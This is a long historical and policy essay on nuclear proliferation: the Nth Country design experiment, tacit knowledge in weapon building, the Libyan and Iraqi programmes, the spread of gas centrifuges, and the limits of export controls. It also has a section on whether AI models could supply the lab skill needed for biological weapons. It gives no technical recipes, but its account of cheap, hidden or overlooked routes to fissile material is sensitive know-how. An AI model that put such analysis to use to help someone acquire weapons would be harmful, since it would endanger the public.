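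The first two recruits, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had just finished doctorates in physics and held one-year appointments at the laboratory. A year was not enough, so the laboratory renewed their appointments. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the project in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. Their instructions were to design a "credible" weapon with a militarily significant explosion, such that a few would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations".

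The physicists could use anything in the open literature and get unclassified help, including time on the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid classified information. They still needed security clearances, because their own designs would be "born secret".

The physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapon designer who edited the summary report, explained that the managers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". A knowledgeable colleague could have revealed with a glance which of their ideas was right, much as Sir William Cook's hint did for the French. To test part of their design, the physicists described the test on paper, and a staff member took the request away. They received results days later and never learned whether these came from real tests or from calculations.

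The physicists chose the harder of the two types of bomb that the Americans had used in 1945, the one that used plutonium. An imaginary "Nth Country Treasury" had ruled that they could afford only one fissile material. They admitted that they could have finished the easier type much sooner, but they thought the harder one had more room for improvement and found it a more appealing problem. They had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one in 1966. In April 1967 they held a "hypothetical test", a paper exercise in place of an explosion. The work had taken three man-years.

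### Would it have exploded?

Dobson and Selden spent the following months briefing officials at the CIA, the State Department, the Atomic Energy Commission and the weapons laboratories. Nobody told them whether their design would work until after their last briefing at Livermore. Dobson recalled decades later that Frank then told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

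Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, warns against relying on that recollection. In a critique included in the 1967 summary, two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, reported that the laboratory's more detailed calculations disagreed with two of the designers' figures. They wrote that confidence in the expected size of the explosion seemed "unwarranted". Wellerstein found nothing in the released text to show that anyone except the three physicists expected the design to perform as planned. His hunch was that it would have produced a fairly weak explosion, if any.

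The documents released in 2025 strengthen the case for success. In his introduction to the briefings, Frank said it was unclassified that the physicists had used only unclassified sources and that they had succeeded. A State Department official who had attended a briefing told colleagues that the three had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". So the laboratory was calling the experiment a success at the time, although its reasons are still secret. Frank and the reviewers may not have disagreed by much. The surviving parts of the critique are mostly about the designers' prediction, and a bomb can miss that prediction by a wide margin and still explode with great force.

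The experiment may make the task look easier than it was for most countries. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory chose its postdoctoral staff strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They had computers that few small countries could have matched in 1964, and a weapons laboratory answered their questions about tests. They also worked among people who knew the secrets. Their report included a section on "possible security leaks" they had noticed at the laboratory and in print, but the censors removed the details, so outsiders cannot judge how well the isolation worked.

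In one respect, though, the experiment may overstate the difficulty. Eby and Germain pointed out that scientists naturally prefer an appealing problem, but that a government might care more about quick results. A real Nth country could have told its physicists to design the easier bomb.

The censors also withheld the physicists' list of sources. All of them were public, and Selden described finding them by looking under the obvious subjects in the library. But a beginner does not know which publications matter or which to believe. The physicists had learned this over three years, and their list could save someone else much of that time. A government can therefore have reason to protect a collection of facts even when it cannot protect any of them separately.

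### What the design left out

In the summary report, C. R. Henry also estimated what a small country would have to spend on a complex that could make several weapons a year. The reactor and processing plants would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and he identified plutonium production as the major expense. Running the plants would take several hundred people, who together would do more than three man-years of work every week. As in the Manhattan Project, design would be a small part of the cost.

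The physicists built nothing. They believed their design had enough engineering detail for a machine shop to make the device, but no shop tried. They also did not have to produce plutonium, shape it, or assemble a weapon without injuring themselves.

The three beginners considered their atomic design credible without a test, but they saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing". If they were right, a small country could perhaps keep an untested atomic bomb secret, but it would have to test, and so reveal itself, to get a hydrogen bomb it could trust. They were not the best authorities on this, but the French designs of 1966 show how badly even experienced designers could go wrong on paper.

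When journalists rediscovered the experiment in 2003, readers worried more about terrorists than about small countries. Selden thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it had real technical skill and "a lot of resources". Wellerstein replied that the experiment has little bearing on the question, because terrorists could settle for a much weaker explosion and would have no reason to attempt such a difficult design. The political scientist John Mueller doubts that they would make the investment at all. He notes that al-Qaeda allegedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons (reported in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment*, 2019).

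### A student's term paper

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb for a term paper in an arms control seminar with Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Lange's column *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, in Princeton's alumni magazine, describes him as an intermittently motivated student who needed a good mark. Phillips wanted to show that no real nuclear secrets were left. He collected what he could find in public sources and guessed at one part that he could not find. He estimated that a bomb would cost $2,000, but that figure cannot have included the plutonium.

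Dyson gave Phillips an A. The two men then went to the press because they thought a finding about what the public could know should be made public. Lange says that French and Pakistani callers asked Phillips for copies and that he refused. People at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work.

The paper could not settle that question. Dyson was an eminent physicist, but he graded it as coursework for an arms control seminar, and his A did not show that the bomb would work. Reviewers with secret data and better computer programs had at least checked the Livermore physicists' work, though they distrusted some of the figures. Wellerstein thinks that since the Manhattan Project the hardest part of designing a bomb has been gaining confidence that it will work. American and Soviet designers gained that confidence from a very large number of test explosions. Phillips could not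 know how far wrong his guess was, or whether the error mattered.

He did show that a resourceful student could work out the outline of a bomb despite secrecy. Specialists already knew this. By 1946, a high-school physics teacher in the Midwest had reportedly used the Smyth Report to make a successful calculation about the bomb. But much of the public still believed there was a secret to the bomb.

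### The case for tacit knowledge

Frank had supervised a successful attempt to design a bomb from library books, but he did not believe that documents were enough. In his introduction to the briefings, he recalled the postwar idea that a secret could pass to another country "on a few pieces of paper". He granted that a "purloined set of official blueprints" might convey some basic facts about fission weapons, but said that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer knowledge and understanding.

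The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi developed this idea in a 1995 article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*. Against the common claim that nobody can uninvent the bomb, they argued that tacit knowledge dies with the people who have it unless they train successors. If nobody designed or built nuclear weapons for, say, two generations, a later government might have all the old documents and still have to reinvent much of the bomb.

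The first of their three kinds of evidence came from Los Alamos, where physicists who already had the basic idea of the bomb greatly underestimated the remaining work. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because he thought designing the weapon would be easy once the material was available. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that three experienced men and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff numbered about 3,000, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had not foreseen.

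The second kind of evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of American weapons laboratories. By then the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still insisted that they needed judgement, which they had learned from senior colleagues and from tests. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Dennis says that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a weapon designer, and that the United States had only 50 fully experienced designers at the height of the Cold War. Manufacturing also depended on judgement. In the late 1980s, Livermore's designers dealt with 150 to 200 queries a month, for each type of weapon, about parts with small nicks or scratches. The factory could not rely on a written rule to decide which ones mattered.

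Many of these witnesses opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had an interest in arguing that designers could learn their craft only from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who favoured a ban also believed in the importance of judgement, as did the computer specialists. An earlier pause in testing, from 1958 to 1961, lends the designers some support. Experienced people left, and younger ones came to trust their calculations. A later test showed that everyone had badly underestimated the effects of ageing on some weapons.

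The third kind of evidence comes from the spread of the bomb to countries that already had design information. The Soviet designers had a detailed description of the American weapon. Their leader was asked why he needed as many as 70 people to copy it, and he ended up needing many times that number. The British had more than twenty veterans of Los Alamos, who wrote a manual from memory in the hope of avoiding "all the laborious Los Alamos work", but they avoided little of it. American officials said that China gave Pakistan a proven design, but the Pakistanis still took several years to master it.

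When the Livermore laboratory opened in 1952, its staff could read everything that Los Alamos had written. Its first two test devices, in 1953, still failed so badly that one left its supporting tower standing. Dennis considers this an excellent example of what people cannot learn from documents, but it is a poor test of that claim because Livermore was deliberately trying something new instead of copying the Los Alamos designs. A better test is how other countries fared with more conventional designs, and their first nuclear tests all seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this counts against their argument.

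### Small programmes that succeeded

The next table uses MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates, some of which are approximate. It leaves out Israel and Pakistan, for which they had no firm date of a first weapon.

| Programme | Start | First test or weapon | Years | Main help from others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | British research and scientists |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Stolen description of the American bomb |
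| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Staff who had worked on fissile material in the war |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Soviet training, a reactor and plant designs |
| India | About 1964 | 1974 | 10 | Experience from civil nuclear power |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | 8 | Civil nuclear training abroad |

MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that every later programme took longer than the first, which would be odd if builders only had to follow instructions. But those times include making fissile material, which they admit they cannot separate from design. The Americans also spent far more than anyone else and were fighting a war.

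The comparison between Britain and France fits their argument poorly. If the crucial knowledge passes mainly from person to person, Britain should have had a large advantage, because some British scientists had held central positions at Los Alamos. The French had nobody who had designed a weapon, yet they also took five years. Britain did start earlier, when there was less to read, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Even so, the French must have found the skills they needed outside any earlier weapons programme.

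Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, found that successful states almost never recruited foreigners for important work. They sent their own scientists abroad to learn, usually in civil nuclear programmes, and then brought them home. In South Africa, five heads of laboratories had trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and one later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Most of what the South Africans learned abroad concerned peaceful technology, but they used it to build a small, covert weapons programme.

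Mackenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, that South Africa took some short cuts and that their research does not rule out somebody making a crude weapon fairly quickly. Most of their interviewees had worked on advanced weapons, which leave little room for error compared with simple ones. The interviewees were also more confident that written knowledge was enough for the step from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. This seems to conflict with the Livermore physicists' belief that a hydrogen bomb needs testing, but the interviewees, unlike the young physicists, had decades of test results to draw on.

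The tacit knowledge behind a first, simple bomb seems to be mostly general skill in handling materials, electronics and explosives. Any country with a nuclear power industry and a modern army has people who possess much of it. Closing the weapons laboratories would erase more specialised knowledge, which matters most for making compact, powerful weapons and keeping old ones reliable. Complete uninvention is therefore unlikely. MacKenzie and Spinardi say that it would also require controlling fissile material and changing what governments want. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes this wider view and writes of "unmaking" the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports the weapons.

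Dennis reaches a more modest conclusion, which the evidence supports better. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at the start, costs more and takes longer, but does not necessarily stop. He calls the lack of such knowledge a "show slower". The delay still helps governments trying to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, because it gives inspections and diplomacy time to work.

### Libya, Iraq and bad management

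Libya could afford to buy much of what it lacked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who ran a smuggling network, sold it enrichment equipment and weapon designs, and apparently promised a complete production system. Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used such a system. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. He gave up the nuclear programme in late 2003 without coming close to a bomb.

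In Libya's nuclear programme, blueprints and machines could not make up for missing skills and absent staff. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed people from both the Libyan and Iraqi programmes, reports in Good Authority's *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (2016) that some Libyan staff stayed away from work because of the commute and others because low pay had led them to take second jobs. Laboratories stood empty when the programme was supposed to be growing. Egyptian employees effectively went on strike in 1977, during a conflict between Egypt and Libya.

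Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, thinks this kind of failure explains a general slowdown. McAllister, Chase and colleagues (2013) discuss his figures with him in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*. Seven states tried to build nuclear weapons between the 1940s and the 1960s, and all succeeded, in an average of seven years. When Hymans wrote, ten more had tried since 1970 and three had succeeded, in an average of seventeen years, although published knowledge had grown and equipment had improved. Iran's attempt was still unresolved.

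Hymans argues that scientists work well when they have enough resources, control their own work and care about the goal. States with strong, rule-bound institutions tend to leave them alone. In what he calls "neo-patrimonial" states, where power depends on personal loyalty to the ruler, politicians interfere and professional standards collapse. He told The Diplomat (2012) that Libya and Iraq were clear examples. South Africa, the only state to succeed quickly after 1970, also fits his argument because it scored well on his measure of government capacity.

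The Soviet Union and China fit Hymans's theory less well. Both were dictatorships where the ruler's favour could mean life or death, yet the Soviet programme was the second fastest in history, as the reviewer Matthew Fuhrmann points out. Hymans replies that good managers can sometimes protect scientists from a bad system. In China, he credits General Nie Rongzhen, who shielded his engineers from political campaigns. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any success in a badly governed state can be attributed to an exceptional manager.

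Iraq is the most disputed case. Before the 1991 Gulf War it had money, trained scientists, relevant computer programs and a great deal of imported equipment, but no bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi blame a shortage of skilled people. Hymans blames political interference, especially after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took charge in 1987. Gaurav Kampani, another reviewer, objects that Saddam had left the scientists largely alone for six years before that, with little result. He thinks the scientific head of the programme chose the wrong equipment and kept his staff from sharing information. Iraq's missile and chemical weapons programmes succeeded under the same government.

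Braut-Hegghammer found that the dictators could not supervise their programmes at all, so she also rejects the idea that they interfered too much. Iraqi managers hid failures and long delays from Saddam, who suspected this but had no institution capable of checking. She thinks Iraq was close to a major breakthrough when the war ended its programme, and that neither ruler made nuclear weapons his first priority.

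These scholars disagree about how weak institutions do their damage, but all think such institutions made it harder to turn purchases into a weapon. It is less certain how much of the slowdown since 1970 this explains. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force that year, exporting countries then tightened their export controls, and the countries that tried later were poorer on the whole. With only seventeen cases, nobody can separate these causes with much confidence.

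The number of people who could design a bomb on paper is a poor predictor of how many countries will have one. By the late 1960s the Livermore experiment had suggested that any country with a few good physicists could produce a design, yet the 15 or 20 nuclear powers Kennedy had warned of never appeared.

### Can AI put tacit knowledge into words?

The argument about tacit knowledge has recently returned in debates about AI and biological weapons. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, warns of a false sense of security among the many people who believe that a chatbot can supply facts but not laboratory skill.

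They start with a Norwegian ultranationalist who did the complex chemistry needed to make an explosive, and with scientists' past efforts to write down difficult virology procedures. From these cases they list what a person needs to succeed at a technical task, and they argue that a language model can put those things into words. They then ask three models from 2024 for help with a demanding laboratory procedure and find that the guidance is accurate. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. The three models are now about two years old, and current models are much more capable.

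Nuclear history gives this argument some support, because part of what people call tacit knowledge is merely unwritten. Carrigan's main example is an Iranian enrichment programme that kept losing centrifuges. The engineers eventually traced the problem to the way technicians handled parts during assembly. They learned this from experience, but anyone who knew the cause could have told them in a sentence, and an AI model might have suggested it when they first described the problem. Equipment can also replace skill. Dennis describes how a standard method of copying DNA once worked only for a technician with "golden hands", until manufacturers built the skill into equipment that any laboratory could buy.

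The older studies also suggest limits to what a model could supply. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who introduced the idea of tacit knowledge, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and a model learns mostly from what people have managed to tell. The British team had both a manual and the people who wrote it, but still had to work out many practical steps again. Weapon designers developed their judgement by watching their predictions fail in tests, and most of those results are secret. Iraq had documents, software and equipment, but not enough people who could use them.

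Brent and McKelvey's experiment also shares a limitation with Phillips's paper and the Livermore design. They judged the instructions, but nobody had to carry them out. Success requires accurate instructions, but many people in the history of the bomb had them and still struggled for years. A more direct test would give novices real but harmless laboratory work, let only some of them consult a model, and compare the results.

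Unlike a stolen blueprint, an AI model can answer questions. Someone whose attempt has failed can describe what happened, get a suggestion and try again. Dennis thinks the lack of tacit knowledge slows programmes mainly through this kind of trial and error, so a good adviser could shorten the delay considerably without passing on a skill in full. The builder of a nuclear weapon would still need fissile material. Biological weapons have no ingredient that is nearly as expensive or as hard to make, so skill accounts for more of the difficulty, and an AI model that helps people acquire that skill faster would remove more of the protection.

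## Cheaper routes to bomb material

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, so governments have focused most of their nuclear controls on that material and the plants that make it. Those controls work best if there are few ways to make the material and all of them require large, expensive plants.

### Why controls rest on material

Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium, but not ideas. Acton, in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, explains that the quantity of each stays the same except inside a reactor, so the uranium entering an enrichment plant must equal the uranium leaving it. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether any of the material a country has declared is missing. They cannot physically stop a government from putting the material in a bomb. Acton compares their work to a burglar alarm rather than a door lock, because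 it deters governments by making them likely to be caught.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required members without nuclear weapons to accept inspections of all their nuclear activities. But the standard inspection agreement gave the IAEA few ways to find undeclared plants. Acton presumes this was because its drafters believed that making fissile material was too large an operation to hide.

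*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes the nuclear engineer Scott Kemp, who contrasts Oak Ridge's main wartime enrichment plant with a small plant using gas centrifuges. The Oak Ridge plant, which used gaseous diffusion, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and covered 44 acres under a single roof. By 1945 it consumed nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build the centrifuge plant. It would fit in a school cafeteria, might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014, and could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year.

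Acton thinks the cost would be much higher, probably at least a few hundred million dollars to develop the technology and enrich uranium on a meaningful scale. The estimates differ partly because Kemp's is for one small plant, while Acton includes development and relies on an estimate for Iran's much larger programme. Even a few hundred million dollars is far below the cost of wartime Oak Ridge, which was roughly $19 billion in 2023 prices.

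### The machine the Americans gave up on

The American bomb programme favoured the centrifuge early on. In 1941 it gave the centrifuge nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein 2012), a review of Kemp's history of the machine. All the work went to Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia. His trial machines kept breaking down, and the Manhattan Project dropped them.

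Kemp argues that Beams could have succeeded. The engineering solutions that later made centrifuges reliable all existed before the Manhattan Project, and most dated from around 1900. Beams started from a flawed design and never found a better one. The Manhattan Project, famous for trying every method at once, usually gave each method to a single laboratory, so one group's failure led the whole country to drop that method. Diffusion worked, so after the war American officials saw little reason to reconsider centrifuges.

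People elsewhere kept working on centrifuges. Wilhelm Groth, one of the German scientists who had studied them during the war, continued at the University of Bonn. The Soviet Union put captured scientists to work on them, including Max Steenbeck and an Austrian physicist, Gernot Zippe. By the mid-1950s this group had solved the main difficulties that had defeated Beams.

The Americans had an early hint of this in 1955, when the CIA wrote up an interview with a returned German prisoner who had worked on Steenbeck's project and who named Zippe as a member of the group. But the prisoner had seen little progress. He recalled a colleague saying that nobody could really expect industry ever to use the system, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

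The Soviets released Zippe in 1956 but did not let him take any notes. "I had it in my head," he recalled in Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb*, a reprint of a 2004 newspaper article. At a meeting in Amsterdam in 1957, he was astonished at how far the West lagged behind his old team. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington to describe the Soviet work. From 1958 he rebuilt the machine in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia, where Beams had failed. The US government then asked him to join its secret programme and become an American. He refused because the offer reminded him too much of his Soviet years, and went to work for industry in West Germany.

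Soviet secrecy had protected the documents, but Zippe took the knowledge abroad. He had helped to make the discovery, so he was neither a spy nor an independent rediscoverer. The commission had a contractor, Union Carbide, build centrifuges based on the Soviet design. Within 15 months, a team of no more than 15 people could make every part and run a set of connected machines. The British veterans of Los Alamos had found weapon design much harder to transfer.

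### Trying to make the centrifuge secret

American officials tried to stop the spread of centrifuges even before they thought the machines were very useful. In 1954 Brazil wanted to buy three from a German firm, but the Allied authorities occupying West Germany refused permission at the request of the United States. Brazil still got them a few years later, according to declassified documents described in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015).

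Zippe's results made the matter urgent. In February 1960 Union Carbide reported that it "would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant that could produce material for a few bombs. Commission officials thought that 20 or more countries had the skill to develop the technology. The commission's chairman, John McCone, and Secretary of State Christian Herter set out to persuade Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their work.

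In August 1960 McCone told a congressional committee that controlling the secret "might be an almost entirely impossible thing", but was worth trying. Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians already had it. Officials replied that they wanted to classify further developments, since they could not withdraw what was already public. Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil was really incapable of copying a machine it had bought. The commission's director of classification said Brazil could not copy it because it lacked the knowledge.

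The Europeans were more willing than the Americans had expected, but they also saw difficulties. German scientists had published widely, and British officials thought that somebody could already use the open literature to enrich uranium for a bomb, if only inefficiently. The American visitors accepted this but passed on a point from Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch work, that the Germans had not released their practical know-how and that this might be the thing to protect. West Germany also feared that secret nuclear research would look like a breach of its promise not to make nuclear weapons.

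By early 1961 the four governments had reached what officials later called a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify the work, but the talks had already leaked. A trade newsletter published an accurate account in the summer of 1960, and in October *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb. The request for secrecy had drawn press attention to the centrifuge, and readers around the world learned that the American government considered it a practical way to make bomb material.

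Union Carbide's studies contain a rare official estimate of what this kind of secrecy might achieve. The company sorted countries into three classes and estimated how many years each class would need to produce bomb-grade uranium with centrifuges. The 1964 study gave separate figures for countries with and without some knowledge of American work.

| Class of country | Examples | 1960 estimate | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
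|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly industrial | Germany, Sweden | 5 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| Intermediate | Israel, Brazil | 6.5 years | About 9 years | About 7 years |
| Non-industrial | Cuba, Egypt | 8 years, with foreign help | Not possible | About 9 years, with foreign advisers and equipment |

By the 1964 figures, keeping American know-how secret would delay an industrial country by three years and an intermediate one by about two. Secrecy would matter most for the poorest countries, although they would also need advisers and imports. These forecasts were not very stable. Between the two studies, the estimated time for an industrial country working alone rose by three years, as much as the delay that the second study attributed to secrecy.

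The United States tightly restricted access to centrifuge work under the agreement. By the end of 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and around half a million for nuclear weapons. Even so, a commission task force concluded in about January 1967 that it could not rule out "significant progress" by a country using only unclassified information.

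### Kemp's study of centrifuge programmes

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014), a former State Department adviser on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, examined how later programmes had fared. He studied the histories of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also used formerly secret American and British government studies.

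Fourteen countries had obtained centrifuges with what Kemp, quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, called "only a minimum of technical and human resources". Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives a slightly different count in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, where he says that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Kemp found only one or two cases, Libya and possibly Iraq, where a state's own institutions seem to have held it back.

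He attributes this to ordinary manufacturing, which has improved almost everywhere while the basic centrifuge has hardly changed since the 1960s. Tools that were once state of the art became common. He says the technical barrier disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s, and he thinks nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or goods that exporters can control. They could also hide a centrifuge plant. A chemist at Oak Ridge had already warned in 1961 that inspectors would have a very poor chance of finding one built to be hidden.

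If Kemp is right, supply-side controls, which deny countries technology, materials or know-how, cannot be the main defence. He would keep some of them because they still hinder other routes to a bomb and make high-performance centrifuges harder to build. They also slow a country down by making it solve problems a supplier could have solved for it. But he wants governments to put more effort into addressing the reasons states want nuclear weapons.

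The count is better evidence about secrecy imposed after some of the knowledge was public than about rediscovery from nothing. A country that worked "without outside help" after 1960 still knew from newspapers that centrifuges could enrich uranium, and its engineers could read the German work published before the agreement. Beams had neither advantage, and he failed despite generous funding. The successes suggest that competent engineers can build a working centrifuge once they know it is possible and have seen part of the method.

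Kemp's claim about developing countries is also partly an extrapolation. Some of the countries that succeeded, such as Italy and Sweden, were industrial and had strong engineering traditions. He argues plausibly that other countries have since reached the required level of industry, but many of them have never tried to build centrifuges. A country with a working centrifuge would also still be several steps away from a bomb.

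### Why buy or steal what you can make?

Several states that could supposedly have developed centrifuges themselves obtained the technology illicitly. Acton reports that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea use machines based on technology taken from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company, and that Brazil and India may do so too. Only 14 states were operating enrichment plants when he wrote in 2016, so at least three of them, and perhaps five, had relied on stolen designs.

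Pakistan based its centrifuges on designs that A. Q. Khan, the engineer who later supplied Libya, stole from Urenco's Dutch plant in the mid-1970s. Its success is therefore not evidence of how easily a country can rediscover the centrifuge. Burr notes that, besides the designs, Khan and his colleagues needed secret purchasing networks to get dual-use equipment. The United States tried only half-heartedly to stop them because it had other Cold War priorities.

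In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery says he thinks the theft slowed Pakistan down. He writes that Khan's plans were incomplete and inaccurate, described a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned, and did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and gave it up in favour of Khan's. Kemp estimates that the resulting design took six years to complete, while countries that developed simple centrifuges for themselves took two years on average.

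Buying from Khan also exposed his customers, because they all needed the same parts and intelligence agencies learned what to look for. American and British agencies knew by 2000 that he was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they had a German-owned ship intercepted after tracking its cargo from the factory. Their knowledge of the machines also helped with the sabotage of Iran's enrichment plant. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was, on balance, a success for those trying to prevent nuclear proliferation.

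It is hard to use the word "success" for a history that includes Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Still, Montgomery shows that Khan's network gave its customers less than people feared. North Korea, for example, made good use of Khan's technology, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium. The comparison between six years and two is less convincing, because many of the countries that developed their own machines had better industry than Pakistan. Pakistan might have taken much longer than two years on its own.

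Montgomery's account is also compatible with much of Kemp's. The buyers lacked confidence in their own engineers and wanted a short cut, so they ordered parts abroad, where foreign agencies could see the orders. The protection therefore depended partly on the buyers' mistake. Another government could learn from this, build a simple machine at home and order much less. Export controls would then reveal little, although they would still deny it the better machines.

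### Routes that nobody was watching

Iraq tried a different shortcut, electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used at Oak Ridge to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later abandoned. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been building plants for it. The New York Times reported in 1991, in *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*, that American analysts had discounted this possibility because the method was slow and inefficient. Most experts had expected Iraq to use centrifuges, and it was working on those too, with imported parts. The electromagnetic plants were largely unknown until an Iraqi engineer defected and described them.

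The 1961 Oak Ridge report that warned about hidden centrifuge plants had made the same mistake. It dismissed the electromagnetic method as "not appealing enough to be seriously considered" for making weapons. This was sound advice for a country that already had better methods, but Iraq needed only enough material for a few bombs and was prepared to waste money and electricity to get it. The Los Angeles Times commentary *If Iraq Can Go Nuclear, Any Third-Rate Power Can* (1991) pointed out that the West had been guarding the newest technology while Iraq used the oldest. Much of what Iraq needed was ordinary industrial equipment, and the method had been public for decades.

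The forgotten route was expensive. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) put the value of the whole programme at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years, and its staff at about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. They judged that the electromagnetic factory had brought Iraq within 18 to 30 months of having enough material for a bomb. So even a very large programme could escape notice when analysts were looking for a different one.

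The discovery led to reforms. In 1997 the IAEA approved an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and lets them visit undeclared sites at short notice. By 2014 it was in force in 118 of the 184 treaty members without nuclear weapons. Supplier countries also overhauled their lists of controlled goods in the 1990s (Scheinman, 2021). The new inspection powers are probably the more important change, because inspectors may find bomb material even if a country made it with equipment that nobody thought to list.

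South Africa's small programme shows the problem with lists even more clearly. Its scientists developed and used their own process for enriching uranium, different from both gaseous diffusion and the ordinary centrifuge. Foreign training had helped produce those scientists, but a ban on selling other countries' machines could not have stopped them from using their own method.

Controls designed around the known, expensive route can miss one that is cheaper, forgotten or new. The people who write the controls tend to ask which method they would choose. They know most about the methods their own country has used, and they have usually rejected the others for reasons that may not matter to a small state that wants a bomb quickly.

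Governments do not always look for the next route to bomb material, even when a domestic company is developing it. In 2012 the American nuclear regulator licensed a plant that would enrich uranium with lasers. The company behind it had boasted that the plant would be smaller than a centrifuge plant and use less energy, which might also make a secret version harder to find. According to Acton, the regulator considered the wider risk of spreading nuclear weapons to be the executive branch's responsibility, and the executive branch ignored that risk. The only assessment by anyone with detailed knowledge of the process came from the company. It was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

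### Working on motives

South Africa dismantled its weapons in 1991 and joined the treaty. Scheinman calls it the only nation to have built nuclear weapons and given them up. Its government no longer wanted a bomb, though its scientists still knew how to enrich uranium and build one.

Most countries with the skill to build a nuclear weapon have never built one. Kemp told MIT News that states such as Italy and Sweden seem content to have the ability in case they need a weapon later. Many value their economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation more than a bomb. Kemp suggests reducing the threats that make governments feel they need nuclear weapons, and making the weapons a source of shame instead of status. He thinks the second would take time and require the United States to reconsider how useful its own arsenal is.

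The political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who thought the spread of nuclear weapons could be a good thing, called its pace "glacial". Kemp's critics can cite this slow spread as evidence that the existing controls work, but it could also be because few governments wanted the weapons. Montgomery himself thinks that weak motivation kept Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany from going beyond exploration. Jenkins believes that most treaty members do not want an arms race with their neighbours.

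These explanations are hard to tell apart because a successful deterrent leaves little evidence. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that economic and political sanctions are effective but that selection effects largely hide their success. A state that fears sanctions may never start a programme, so the visible cases mostly involve states that were willing to endure sanctions. Anyone who judged sanctions only by those cases would underestimate them.

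Sanctions affect motives by making a weapon less attractive, but they don't make it harder to build. Inspections also affect motives if a government expects to be punished when it is caught. Acton thinks IAEA inspections are an important reason nuclear weapons have spread much more slowly than nuclear technology. Export controls can help even when they fail to block a purchase, since a suspicious order may be the first sign of a secret programme. The choice between controlling supply and changing motives is therefore less stark than Kemp's title suggests.

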